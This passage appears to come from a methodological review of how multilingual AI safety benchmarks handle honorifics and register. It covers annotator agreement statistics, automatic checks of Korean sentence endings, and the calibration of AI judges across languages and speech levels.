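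In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) warns of regional, dialectal and generational bias in the labels of J-PragEval, a Japanese test of honorifics and other features that depend on context. He advises researchers to describe their annotators, report agreement and publish scores by group. A safety benchmark's annotators should resemble the users whose requests its prompts represent.

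The translator should not be the only reviewer. A translator who has misunderstood an instruction will check the work against the same misunderstanding. Suppose the experimenter asks for *haeyo* without *-si-*, but the translator thinks 주세요 is the plain *haeyo* form. The translator will write 알려 주세요 instead of 알려 줘요 and approve every prompt. Translators also remember the speaker they imagined, so an ending that would puzzle a new reader can seem natural to them. They are still worth consulting because they can explain why they chose a form.

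### What recent studies did

Unlike many translated benchmarks, *HerHealthEval*, by Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026), includes register in its translation review. It tests whether models understand questions about women's health in English, French and Arabic. Each of its 90 cases has six versions, including clinical, everyday, indirect and worried ones. A language model was told to preserve meaning and register when translating into French and Arabic, and software checked the structure of the translations. Native speakers then reviewed them for meaning, register and naturalness. A professional medical translator also checked the Arabic, including its grammar and terminology.

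Albattra and colleagues do not report the number of reviewers or how well they agreed, which makes one of their results harder to interpret. A general-purpose Qwen model gave all six versions of a case the same risk rating for 64.4% of English cases, 54.4% of French cases and 45.6% of Arabic cases. One version deliberately omits information, so some variation is reasonable in every language. The lower figures in French and Arabic might mean that the model is more sensitive to register in those languages, or that the translated versions of a case differ more from one another than the English ones do. Ratings from several independent reviewers would help distinguish these explanations.

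The same study shows the need to check labels as well as prompts. A keyword rule designed for English had assigned risk labels to French and Arabic training data. A model trained with those labels classified 99.4% of the French and Arabic cases that needed a doctor as routine. When the researchers took the labels from the English source instead, the rate fell to 57.2% in French and 55.8% in Arabic. Most of the apparent failure to understand those languages came from the labelling.

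One person, Braun, wrote all 224 items in the first version of J-PragEval, 56 for each of four features, and reviewed them against a style guide. Each item has an agreement value, and the averages for the four features range from 0.97 to 0.99. Braun does not identify the annotators, say how many there were or explain how the values were calculated. He also removed items below 0.6, which raised the averages. He plans independent annotation by native speakers for the next version.

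The items on refusals had a serious problem that even real agreement of 0.99 would not have revealed. Each item pairs an indirect refusal, which suits the situation, with a direct one, which does not. Braun found that the indirect refusals were much longer on average, and that the scenarios differed in more than the feature he was testing. Annotators choosing the more appropriate refusal have no reason to notice its length.

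| | Who judged the text | Preparation | Reported agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenzer and colleagues, forms | one native speaker | codebook and one practice email in English | none |
| Tenzer and colleagues, effect | 50 native speakers | none needed | none |
| Albattra and colleagues | native speakers, plus a medical translator for Arabic | not described | none |
| Braun | the author and unidentified annotators | style guide | 0.97 to 0.99, method not explained |
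| Imamovic and colleagues | 24 students and a senior researcher | one semester | alpha of 0.19 to 0.38 among students |

The study that describes its raters most fully has the lowest agreement figures, so the blanks elsewhere in the table shouldn't be read as better agreement. Tenzer and colleagues' researcher and native speaker labelled the five English emails independently before resolving their differences, so they could have calculated agreement for those emails. The native speaker then labelled the Japanese translations by herself. She found the honorific passive three times in the bare translations, once in those for a described reader and twice in those with etiquette guidance. With counts this small, a second rater who disagreed about two examples could have reversed the order.

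Tenzer and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.970 for the panel, but this statistic measures whether people who gave high scores on one question also gave high scores on the others. If half the panel scored every email 7 and the other half 3, alpha would be 1, even though the two halves disagreed about every email.

### A procedure for rating honorifics

Together, these studies cover most of a procedure for honorifics, though none offers a complete one. The middle column of the table lists what the studies did or recommended. The last column lists untested additions inferred from the problems described so far.

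| Step | From the studies | Inferred for honorifics |
|---|---|---|
| Write definitions | Tenzer and colleagues used a codebook with examples; Imamovic and colleagues concluded that guidelines must state exactly what to label | label every sentence ending, and record *-si-* separately |
| Practise | Tenzer and colleagues practised on an email from outside the study; Imamovic and colleagues' students practised for a semester | practise in the language of the prompts, with some mixed forms |
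| Rate independently and blind | Tenzer and colleagues' panel saw translations in random order without the English | hide the assigned speech level, and plant some known errors |
| Calculate agreement before discussion | Imamovic and colleagues calculated agreement from labels the students had not discussed with each other | report speech level, *-si-* and mixing separately |
| Discuss and adjudicate | Tenzer and colleagues' coders resolved differences line by line; Imamovic and colleagues recommend discussion | give unresolved cases to a specialist who neither translated nor rated the prompts |
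| Publish the ratings | Braun recommends describing the annotators and publishing scores by group | publish each rater's original labels alongside the final ones |

The definitions need to cover awkward cases such as quoted speech. In 친구에게 "문 닫아"라고 전해 주세요 (*chinguege "mun dada"rago jeonhae juseyo*, "please tell my friend, 'Close the door'"), the quoted command is in *hae* but the request is in *haeyo*. Harmful prompts that ask for a threatening message or a fake advertisement may contain many such quotations. A rater who labels every ending without distinguishing quotations would wrongly report register mixing.

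Hiding the assigned level matters because a rater who knows that a prompt should be in *haeyo* may see what they expect. Planted errors test whether raters are paying attention. If a researcher adds 20 prompts with a known wrong ending and a rater catches only 12, that rater has probably missed many of the real errors too.

Calculating agreement after discussion would be misleading, since raters who have talked until they agree will have matching labels. The discussion is still useful for the final labels. One of Imamovic and colleagues' students missed that "we got really badly lost" was evaluative, and the researchers think that talking with the other student would have corrected this quickly. The original labels should also be kept after the specialist decides, so that readers can see which prompts were difficult.

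Tenzer and colleagues' main coding took about 50 hours for 20 emails, though their codebook covered far more than honorifics. A team that cannot carry out the whole procedure for thousands of prompts could have one trained rater label everything and a second rater label a random sample.

### Measuring agreement on labels

Suppose two trained raters label 100 Korean prompts as *haeyo* or *hapsyo*.

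| | Rater B: *haeyo* | Rater B: *hapsyo* |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: *haeyo* | 60 | 10 |
| Rater A: *hapsyo* | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 prompts, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each rater chose *haeyo* 70 times and *hapsyo* 30 times. Two people who used the labels in those proportions without reading the prompts would both choose *haeyo* 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose *hapsyo* 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Their expected agreement would be 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

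kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0.52 is poor for a grammatical judgment. The raters should review their 20 disagreements before anyone uses the labels. If most involve 주세요, one rater may be treating *-si-* as a sign of *hapsyo*, and a clearer definition would fix this.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the prompts belong to one level, as they should in a well-made *haeyo* condition. Suppose both raters choose *haeyo* for 90 of 100 prompts, and each chooses *hapsyo* for a different five of the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The raters may be good at recognising *haeyo*, but the result provides no evidence that they can recognise *hapsyo*. Mixing prompts from the *haeyo* and *hapsyo*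 conditions before rating would give a fairer test.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters and with missing ratings, so each rater can label a different part of a large benchmark as long as the parts overlap. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

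For alpha, the chance figure is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (140 *haeyo* and 60 *hapsyo*) will differ, which is 42.2%. The raters disagreed on 20% of the prompts, so alpha is 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.422), or about 0.53. It is nearly the same as kappa because there are two raters, two possible labels and no missing data.

Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, which is useful for ratings of respect. One common version squares the difference between two ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, two people who rate a prompt 6 and 7 add 1 to the disagreement, while two who rate it 2 and 7 add 25. Labels such as *haeyo* and *hapsyo* are better treated as separate categories, where any difference counts fully.

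### How many raters are enough

Ratings of effect vary from person to person, but averaging several people's ratings gives a more stable score. Suppose each rating is the sum of how respectful the prompt seems to a typical reader and the rater's random error. If these two parts have equal variance, half of the variance in one person's ratings comes from real differences between prompts, so the reliability of a single rater is 0.50.

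Averaging the scores of *k* independent raters divides the variance of the errors by *k* and leaves the real differences alone. The Spearman-Brown formula uses this to predict the reliability of the average, where *r* is the reliability of one rater:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Raters | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 ÷ 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 ÷ 3 | 0.83 |
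| 9 | 4.5 ÷ 5 | 0.90 |

The gain in reliability from each added rater shrinks quickly, so five raters may be a reasonable number here. If one rater's reliability were only 0.20, it would take 12 raters to reach 0.75. A small pilot can provide an estimate of one rater's reliability.

The formula applies to average scores, not to labels, which researchers often combine by majority vote. If three raters each labeled 90% of prompts correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be correct for about 97% of prompts.

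Both calculations fail when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a benchmark is meant to represent young adults' requests. On average, young adults rate *haeyo* prompts two points more respectful than *hae* prompts, while professors rate them three points more respectful in this example. Averaging the ratings of 50 professors gives a precise estimate of three points, but the correct figure for young adults is two. Reliability may also look better than it should, because a bias that shifts every professor's scores in the same direction makes the professors agree more.

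For the talks on entertainment in Imamovic and colleagues' study, the students' agreement on which sentences were evaluative was among the highest of any subject, but it was among the lowest when the researchers added the senior researcher's labels. The students may have shared a misunderstanding, although the senior researcher could also have been wrong.

Raters may agree because they are right or because they share a bias or a mistaken definition, and adding more raters of the same kind would not show which. When raters judge the effect of an honorific, a researcher can recruit people of different ages, regions and genders, and compare the groups before averaging their ratings. When raters label honorific forms, a specialist who did not train them can label a random sample that includes prompts on which they all agreed. If the specialist finds the Korean honorific suffix *-si-* in prompts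 that every rater marked as lacking it, the definitions need correcting, even if kappa was high.

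## Automatic checks of honorific form and AI judges

Trained raters need a long time to label every sentence ending in thousands of prompts, but software can do much of this work. Korean marks speech level at the end of the sentence, so a program can identify it by comparing the last syllables with a list of endings. Jeong and colleagues built such a check into LoCar, their test of Korean in-car assistants, because AI judges working alone often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*.

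### An ending check followed by AI judges

Jeong and colleagues told each assistant which speech level to use. GPT-4o-mini split the reply into sentences, and a program searched them for endings that belong to another level. A reply failed if it had even one such ending. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.1) then read the replies that passed and decided by majority vote. The judges were also instructed to fail any reply that mixed levels.

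The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels. A first round of labelling exposed vague definitions, so they discarded 696 of its 1,908 labels, clarified the instructions and collected 1,200 more. This produced 803 items, each labelled by three annotators, covering all 13 of LoCar's measures, but only 251 of the items concern speech level.

| Assigned level | Replies | Approved by most annotators | Annotators unanimous | Fleiss's kappa |
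|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hae* | 101 | 70 | 98 | 0.95 |
| *haeyo* | 96 | 56 | 82 | 0.80 |
| *hapsyo* | 54 | 21 | 40 | 0.65 |

The next table gives the share of replies on which each candidate judge matched the annotators' majority, first alone and then with the ending check.

| Judge | *hae* | *haeyo* | *hapsyo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 1.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.75 → 0.93 | 0.48 → 1.00 |
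| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.93 | 0.50 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.96 |
| HCX-DASH-002 | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.92 | 0.39 → 1.00 |
| Kanana 1.5 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.39 → 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 0.92 | 0.39 → 1.00 |
| Average | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.93 | 0.56 → 0.97 |

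Across all judges and levels, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.94. The 0.69 figure includes five judges that the researchers didn't select. The three they selected averaged 0.79 without the check, so the check raised the finished system's agreement by about 15 points.

Annotators approved 21 of the 54 *hapsyo* replies, so a judge that approved every reply would score 0.39. The three scores of 0.39 for *hapsyo* probably come from judges that did this or came close to it. If so, the ending check made all the correct rejections by itself and matched the annotators' majority on all 54 replies.

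An AI judge placed after the check can only reject more replies. DeepSeek's score of 0.87 means that, even with the check, it disagreed with the annotators on seven *hapsyo* replies, probably by rejecting acceptable ones. For *hapsyo*, the check may be more accurate without an AI judge.

These results need confirming on new replies, because the researchers used the same 251 replies both to discover the judges' confusion and to measure the improvement. There are also only 54 *hapsyo* replies, so even a perfect score on them is compatible with an error rate of around 5%.

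### Where an ending check goes wrong

LoCar's published list of typical endings has 요 (*yo*) for *haeyo*; 오 (*o*), 다 (*da*) and 까 (*kka*) for *hapsyo*; and 어 (*eo*), 해 (*hae*), 야 (*ya*), 다 and 까 for *hae*. Because *hapsyo* and *hae* share 다 and 까, a *hapsyo* statement such as 닫습니다 (*datseumnida*, "I close it") passes the check in a *hae* condition, and only the AI judges can catch it. This may be why the check helped least with *hae*.

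A longer pattern would separate the two levels. *Hapsyo* statements end in 니다 (*nida*) after a syllable that ends in the consonant ㅂ. The program has to check for the consonant too, because the plain form 아니다 (*anida*, "is not") also ends in 니다.

Searching for wrong endings also misses errors when the list is incomplete. The command 닫아 ends in 아 (*a*), which is not on the list, so a program that checks only for listed endings would accept it as *haeyo*. Requiring every *haeyo* sentence to end in 요 would catch this error.

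Even that rule fails on fragments. 도움 필요 (*doum piryo*, "help needed") ends in 요 only because the noun 필요 does, and it has no speech level. 알려 주세요, 계좌 만드는 법 (*allyeo juseyo, gyejwa mandeuneun beop*, "please tell me, how to open an account") is a *haeyo* request but ends in a noun. LoCar checks assistants' replies, which are mostly complete sentences. Users' prompts contain more fragments, so a program that checks prompts needs a "no speech level" category and a person to review the prompts assigned to it.

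Quotations can cause false reports of register mixing here too, if the software splits a text at the closing quotation mark.

Referent honorifics such as *-si-* need a different check. Searching for the syllable 시 (*si*) does not work, because it begins ordinary words such as 시간 (*sigan*, "time") and contraction hides it in 세요. A morphological analyser, which splits words into their grammatical parts, can usually find the suffix but cannot check whether it honours the right person. Sekizawa and Yanaka dealt with this in their Japanese test by adding a sentence that states the relationships between the people involved.

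An AI labeller can find many referent honorifics, though its accuracy may differ between languages. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), a study of honorifics in Hindi and Bengali, GPT-4o's labels matched two human annotators' labels in 92% and 93% of Hindi cases, but in only 85% of Bengali cases. In Bengali, it rarely marked honorifics that the annotators had not marked, but it missed about 15% of those they had. A researcher who used this labeller to count honorifics would undercount them in Bengali and could mistake the shortfall for a cultural difference.

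Japanese has many more forms to list, so researchers sometimes train a classifier instead. *Towards better evaluation for Formality-Controlled English-Japanese Machine Translation* (Marrese-Taylor, Wang and Matsuo, 2023) describes one that labels sentences as formal, polite or informal. A classifier can learn cues that nobody thought to list, including irrelevant ones. This one's training data include formal sentences collected from websites, so it might partly learn to recognize the topics of those websites.

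No check of form can determine whether a change of level is deliberate. *Beyond politeness* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), for example, examines how writers of Japanese dating profiles use polite and plain forms strategically. LoCar's rule against all mixing suits an assistant instructed to keep to one level, but it would reject many natural messages between people.

### Scoring honorifics against a relationship

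A correctly formed honorific can still be wrong for the recipient. In *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026) try to automate this judgement with JaSocial, which scores how well a model's email suits the social situation. Their earlier design paper, *JaSocial* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025), starts from 1,200 Japanese emails, 200 for each of six relationships: student to professor, student to friend, teacher to student, employee to superior, employee to colleague, and employee to subordinate.

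Classifiers first infer the relationship between sender and recipient from the email. They then label what each sentence does, such as thanking or requesting, and which kind of honorific it uses. The system calculates the share of sentences with each label (two requests in ten sentences is 20%) and compares these shares with those typical of the relationship. A student's enquiry to a teacher, for example, should consist mainly of requests and thanks and use mostly humble forms. The final score is a weighted average of three match scores, each from 0 to 1, for the relationship, the purposes of the sentences and the honorifics.

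An average can hide a serious mistake. With equal weights, an email that scores 1 for relationship, 1 for purpose and 0.4 for honorifics gets 0.8 overall. Counting honorifics also doesn't show whom they honour. A student who asks *sensei wa itsu mairimasu ka* ("when are you coming, Professor?") uses a humble verb for the professor's action, which needs the respectful *irasshaimasu*. The sentence is rude, but it could raise the score because it adds to the share of humble forms.

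The score therefore needs two comparisons with human judgement. People's labels on the emails can test whether the classifiers recognise a humble verb. Japanese readers who rate complete emails without seeing the labels can test whether a high score means a suitable email. The 2025 paper left building and testing the classifiers to later work. Other researchers can now make both comparisons with the emails and evaluation code released in 2026, and they should include emails that apply humble verbs to the wrong person.

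### Judging the response

In a safety benchmark, the AI judge must decide whether an answer is safe, which is harder than checking endings. LoCar included 31 replies to harmful questions, such as a request for a remote mountain on which to abandon a dog. Its annotators agreed well with each other (kappa 0.82), but the candidate judges matched them on between 41% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 93% (DeepSeek) of the replies. The three-judge vote matched them on 90%. It approved every reply that the annotators had approved, but also about three of the 17 that they had rejected, and errors of this kind make models look safer than they are.

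Working through English can introduce other errors. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Annotators marked phrases that refuted the statement, pushed back indirectly, praised it or confirmed it. For the four languages other than English, a lead annotator first labelled English translations, and two native speakers per language then revised the labels on the original text. Both German speakers, for instance, rejected "praise" as a label for *bildhafte* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical"), whose English translations look like compliments.

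The same problem could affect refusals. A Korean assistant might decline a request with 조금 어렵습니다 (*jogeum eoryeopseumnida*), literally "it is a little difficult". A judge working from the translation could mistake this refusal for a remark about the task. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, most responses that pushed back in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba did so only indirectly, so a judge that looked for explicit corrections would have missed most of them.

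The study used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the full set of responses, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

| | English | German | Chinese | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two native speakers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Between the native speakers and Gemini | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Yoruba has the highest agreement between native speakers and the lowest between native speakers and Gemini. Gemini may be weaker in Yoruba, in which case some of the reported differences between languages come from the judge. The native speakers' agreement may also be too high outside English, because both started from the same suggested labels and would agree wherever neither changed one. Having a third speaker label some responses without seeing the suggestions would show how much they influenced the first two.

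AI judges also react to how a text is written. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with native speakers' rewrites of them. Each of 1,536 Japanese raters read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 for fluency, status (such as competence) and solidarity (such as warmth). Six models rated 145 matched pairs. The table gives the average penalty for learners' emails.

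| | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.11 points | 0.95 points |
| Status | 0.57 points | 0.62 points |
| Solidarity | 0.49 points | about 0.22 points |

All six models penalised the learners, but all understated the penalty for solidarity, which covers how approachable and considerate a writer seems. A panel judging the effect of an honorific would rate something similar, so an AI judge that rates fluency well could still be a poor substitute for the panel.

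The models' ratings also differed by the learners' native language, whereas the human ratings showed no significant difference between the groups. Orita and colleagues suggest that models process the text in finer detail and people respond to the writer as an outsider. Part of the contrast may be statistical, because each email had only four or five human raters, whose individual tastes add noise, while each model gave one repeatable rating per email. Small differences between groups are therefore easier to detect in the models' scores.

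Machine-translated prompts and answers can resemble learners' writing. If a judge scores the quality of answers as well as their safety, awkward Korean or Japanese could lower the score even when the content is the same as in the English version.

### Why agreement between AI judges is not enough

AI judges can share errors, just as human raters can, so agreement between several judges is weaker evidence of reliability than researchers often assume. Suppose three judges are each right about 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 68% of answers, and the majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every answer, but the majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

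LoCar's results suggest that its judges share many errors. With the ending check, each of the three judges matched the annotators on 93% of *haeyo* replies, and so did their majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the vote could have matched on nearly 99%. The shared check explains some of this, because a reply it wrongly rejects stays rejected whichever judge is used. But the check does not apply to the labels for harmful questions, and the vote did no better there (90%) than DeepSeek alone (93%).

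AI judges may also agree because they share the same tastes. In *Email in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had people and models write emails for difficult workplace situations. Larger models agreed more with one another about the emails' quality. When AI models judged the emails, people succeeded 23.5% of the time and models 48% to 54%. The models may have written better emails, but judges that prefer the style of other models would produce the same result, and the judges' agreement is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

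An AI judge can give consistent ratings and still be wrong. Orita and colleagues tested whether models gave the same ratings three times in a row and excluded two that did not, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The remaining six still understated the solidarity penalty.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, has the model under test translate an English sentence into another language and back. Judges from three providers then compare the two English texts, so they do not need to be highly skilled in Korean or Kinyarwanda. The researchers also compared the panel with professional annotators and measured whether judges favoured their own output. Agreement within the panel could not have settled either question. For honorifics, the design has the same weakness as any back-translation, because the Korean ending is lost before the judges see the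 text.

Results on M-GATE's other main task are a reason to be wary of judges that read the original language. Linguists wrote sentences that depend on grammar absent from English, and models had to decide whether each was correct. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected grammatical ones. Burkert and colleagues chose the items for their difficulty, so models would do better on ordinary text. But LoCar shows a similar bias towards acceptance, with several judges seeming to have approved almost everything.

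### What software can take over

The evidence supports handing some tasks to software and keeping people on others.

| Task | Automatic method | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Find wrong endings in complete Korean sentences | check every sentence against a list | read what the check flags, and a sample of what it passes |
| Find *-si-*, or Japanese respectful and humble verbs | morphological analyser or AI labeller | confirm that each form honours the right person |
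| Decide whether a shift is deliberate, or how respectful it sounds | none that can stand alone | ratings from a panel of native speakers |
| Label answers as safe or unsafe | AI judge | calibration in each language and at each speech level |

For the first task, LoCar's *haeyo* figures allow a rough estimate of the review time saved. The full system rejected 91% of the replies that people had rejected and about 6% of those they had approved. Suppose it did equally well on 1,000 *haeyo* prompts, 20 of them at the wrong level. It would flag about 18 of the 20 and about 59 correct prompts. A trained rater could read those 77 in an hour or two, whereas deleting them automatically would mostly remove correct prompts.

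Calibrating the safety judge takes more work. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Korean. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it catches 95% of the unsafe ones in English and only 82% in Korean, which is about the rate at which LoCar's judges caught badly handled harmful questions. It would report attack success rates of 28.5% in English and 24.6% in Korean, so the model would look 3.9 points safer in Korean only because the judge missed more unsafe answers there.

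Dividing each reported rate by the judge's catch rate recovers the 30%, if the researcher knows the catch rate. LoCar's figure is based on 17 replies and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 57% to 96%, so the corrected Korean figure could be anywhere from 26% to 43%. Estimating a catch rate near 82% to within 5 points would require native speakers to identify about 230 unsafe answers and compare their labels with the judge's. An experiment that compares *hae* with *haeyo* would need about 230 unsafe answers at each speech level.

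A test that takes less work can show whether honorifics affect the judge's labels. The researcher takes a few hundred Korean answers, changes only their endings from *haeyo* to *hae*, has a native speaker confirm that nothing else changed, and runs the judge on both versions. If the judge labels the *hae* versions unsafe more often, part of any difference between speech levels in the main experiment may come from the judge.
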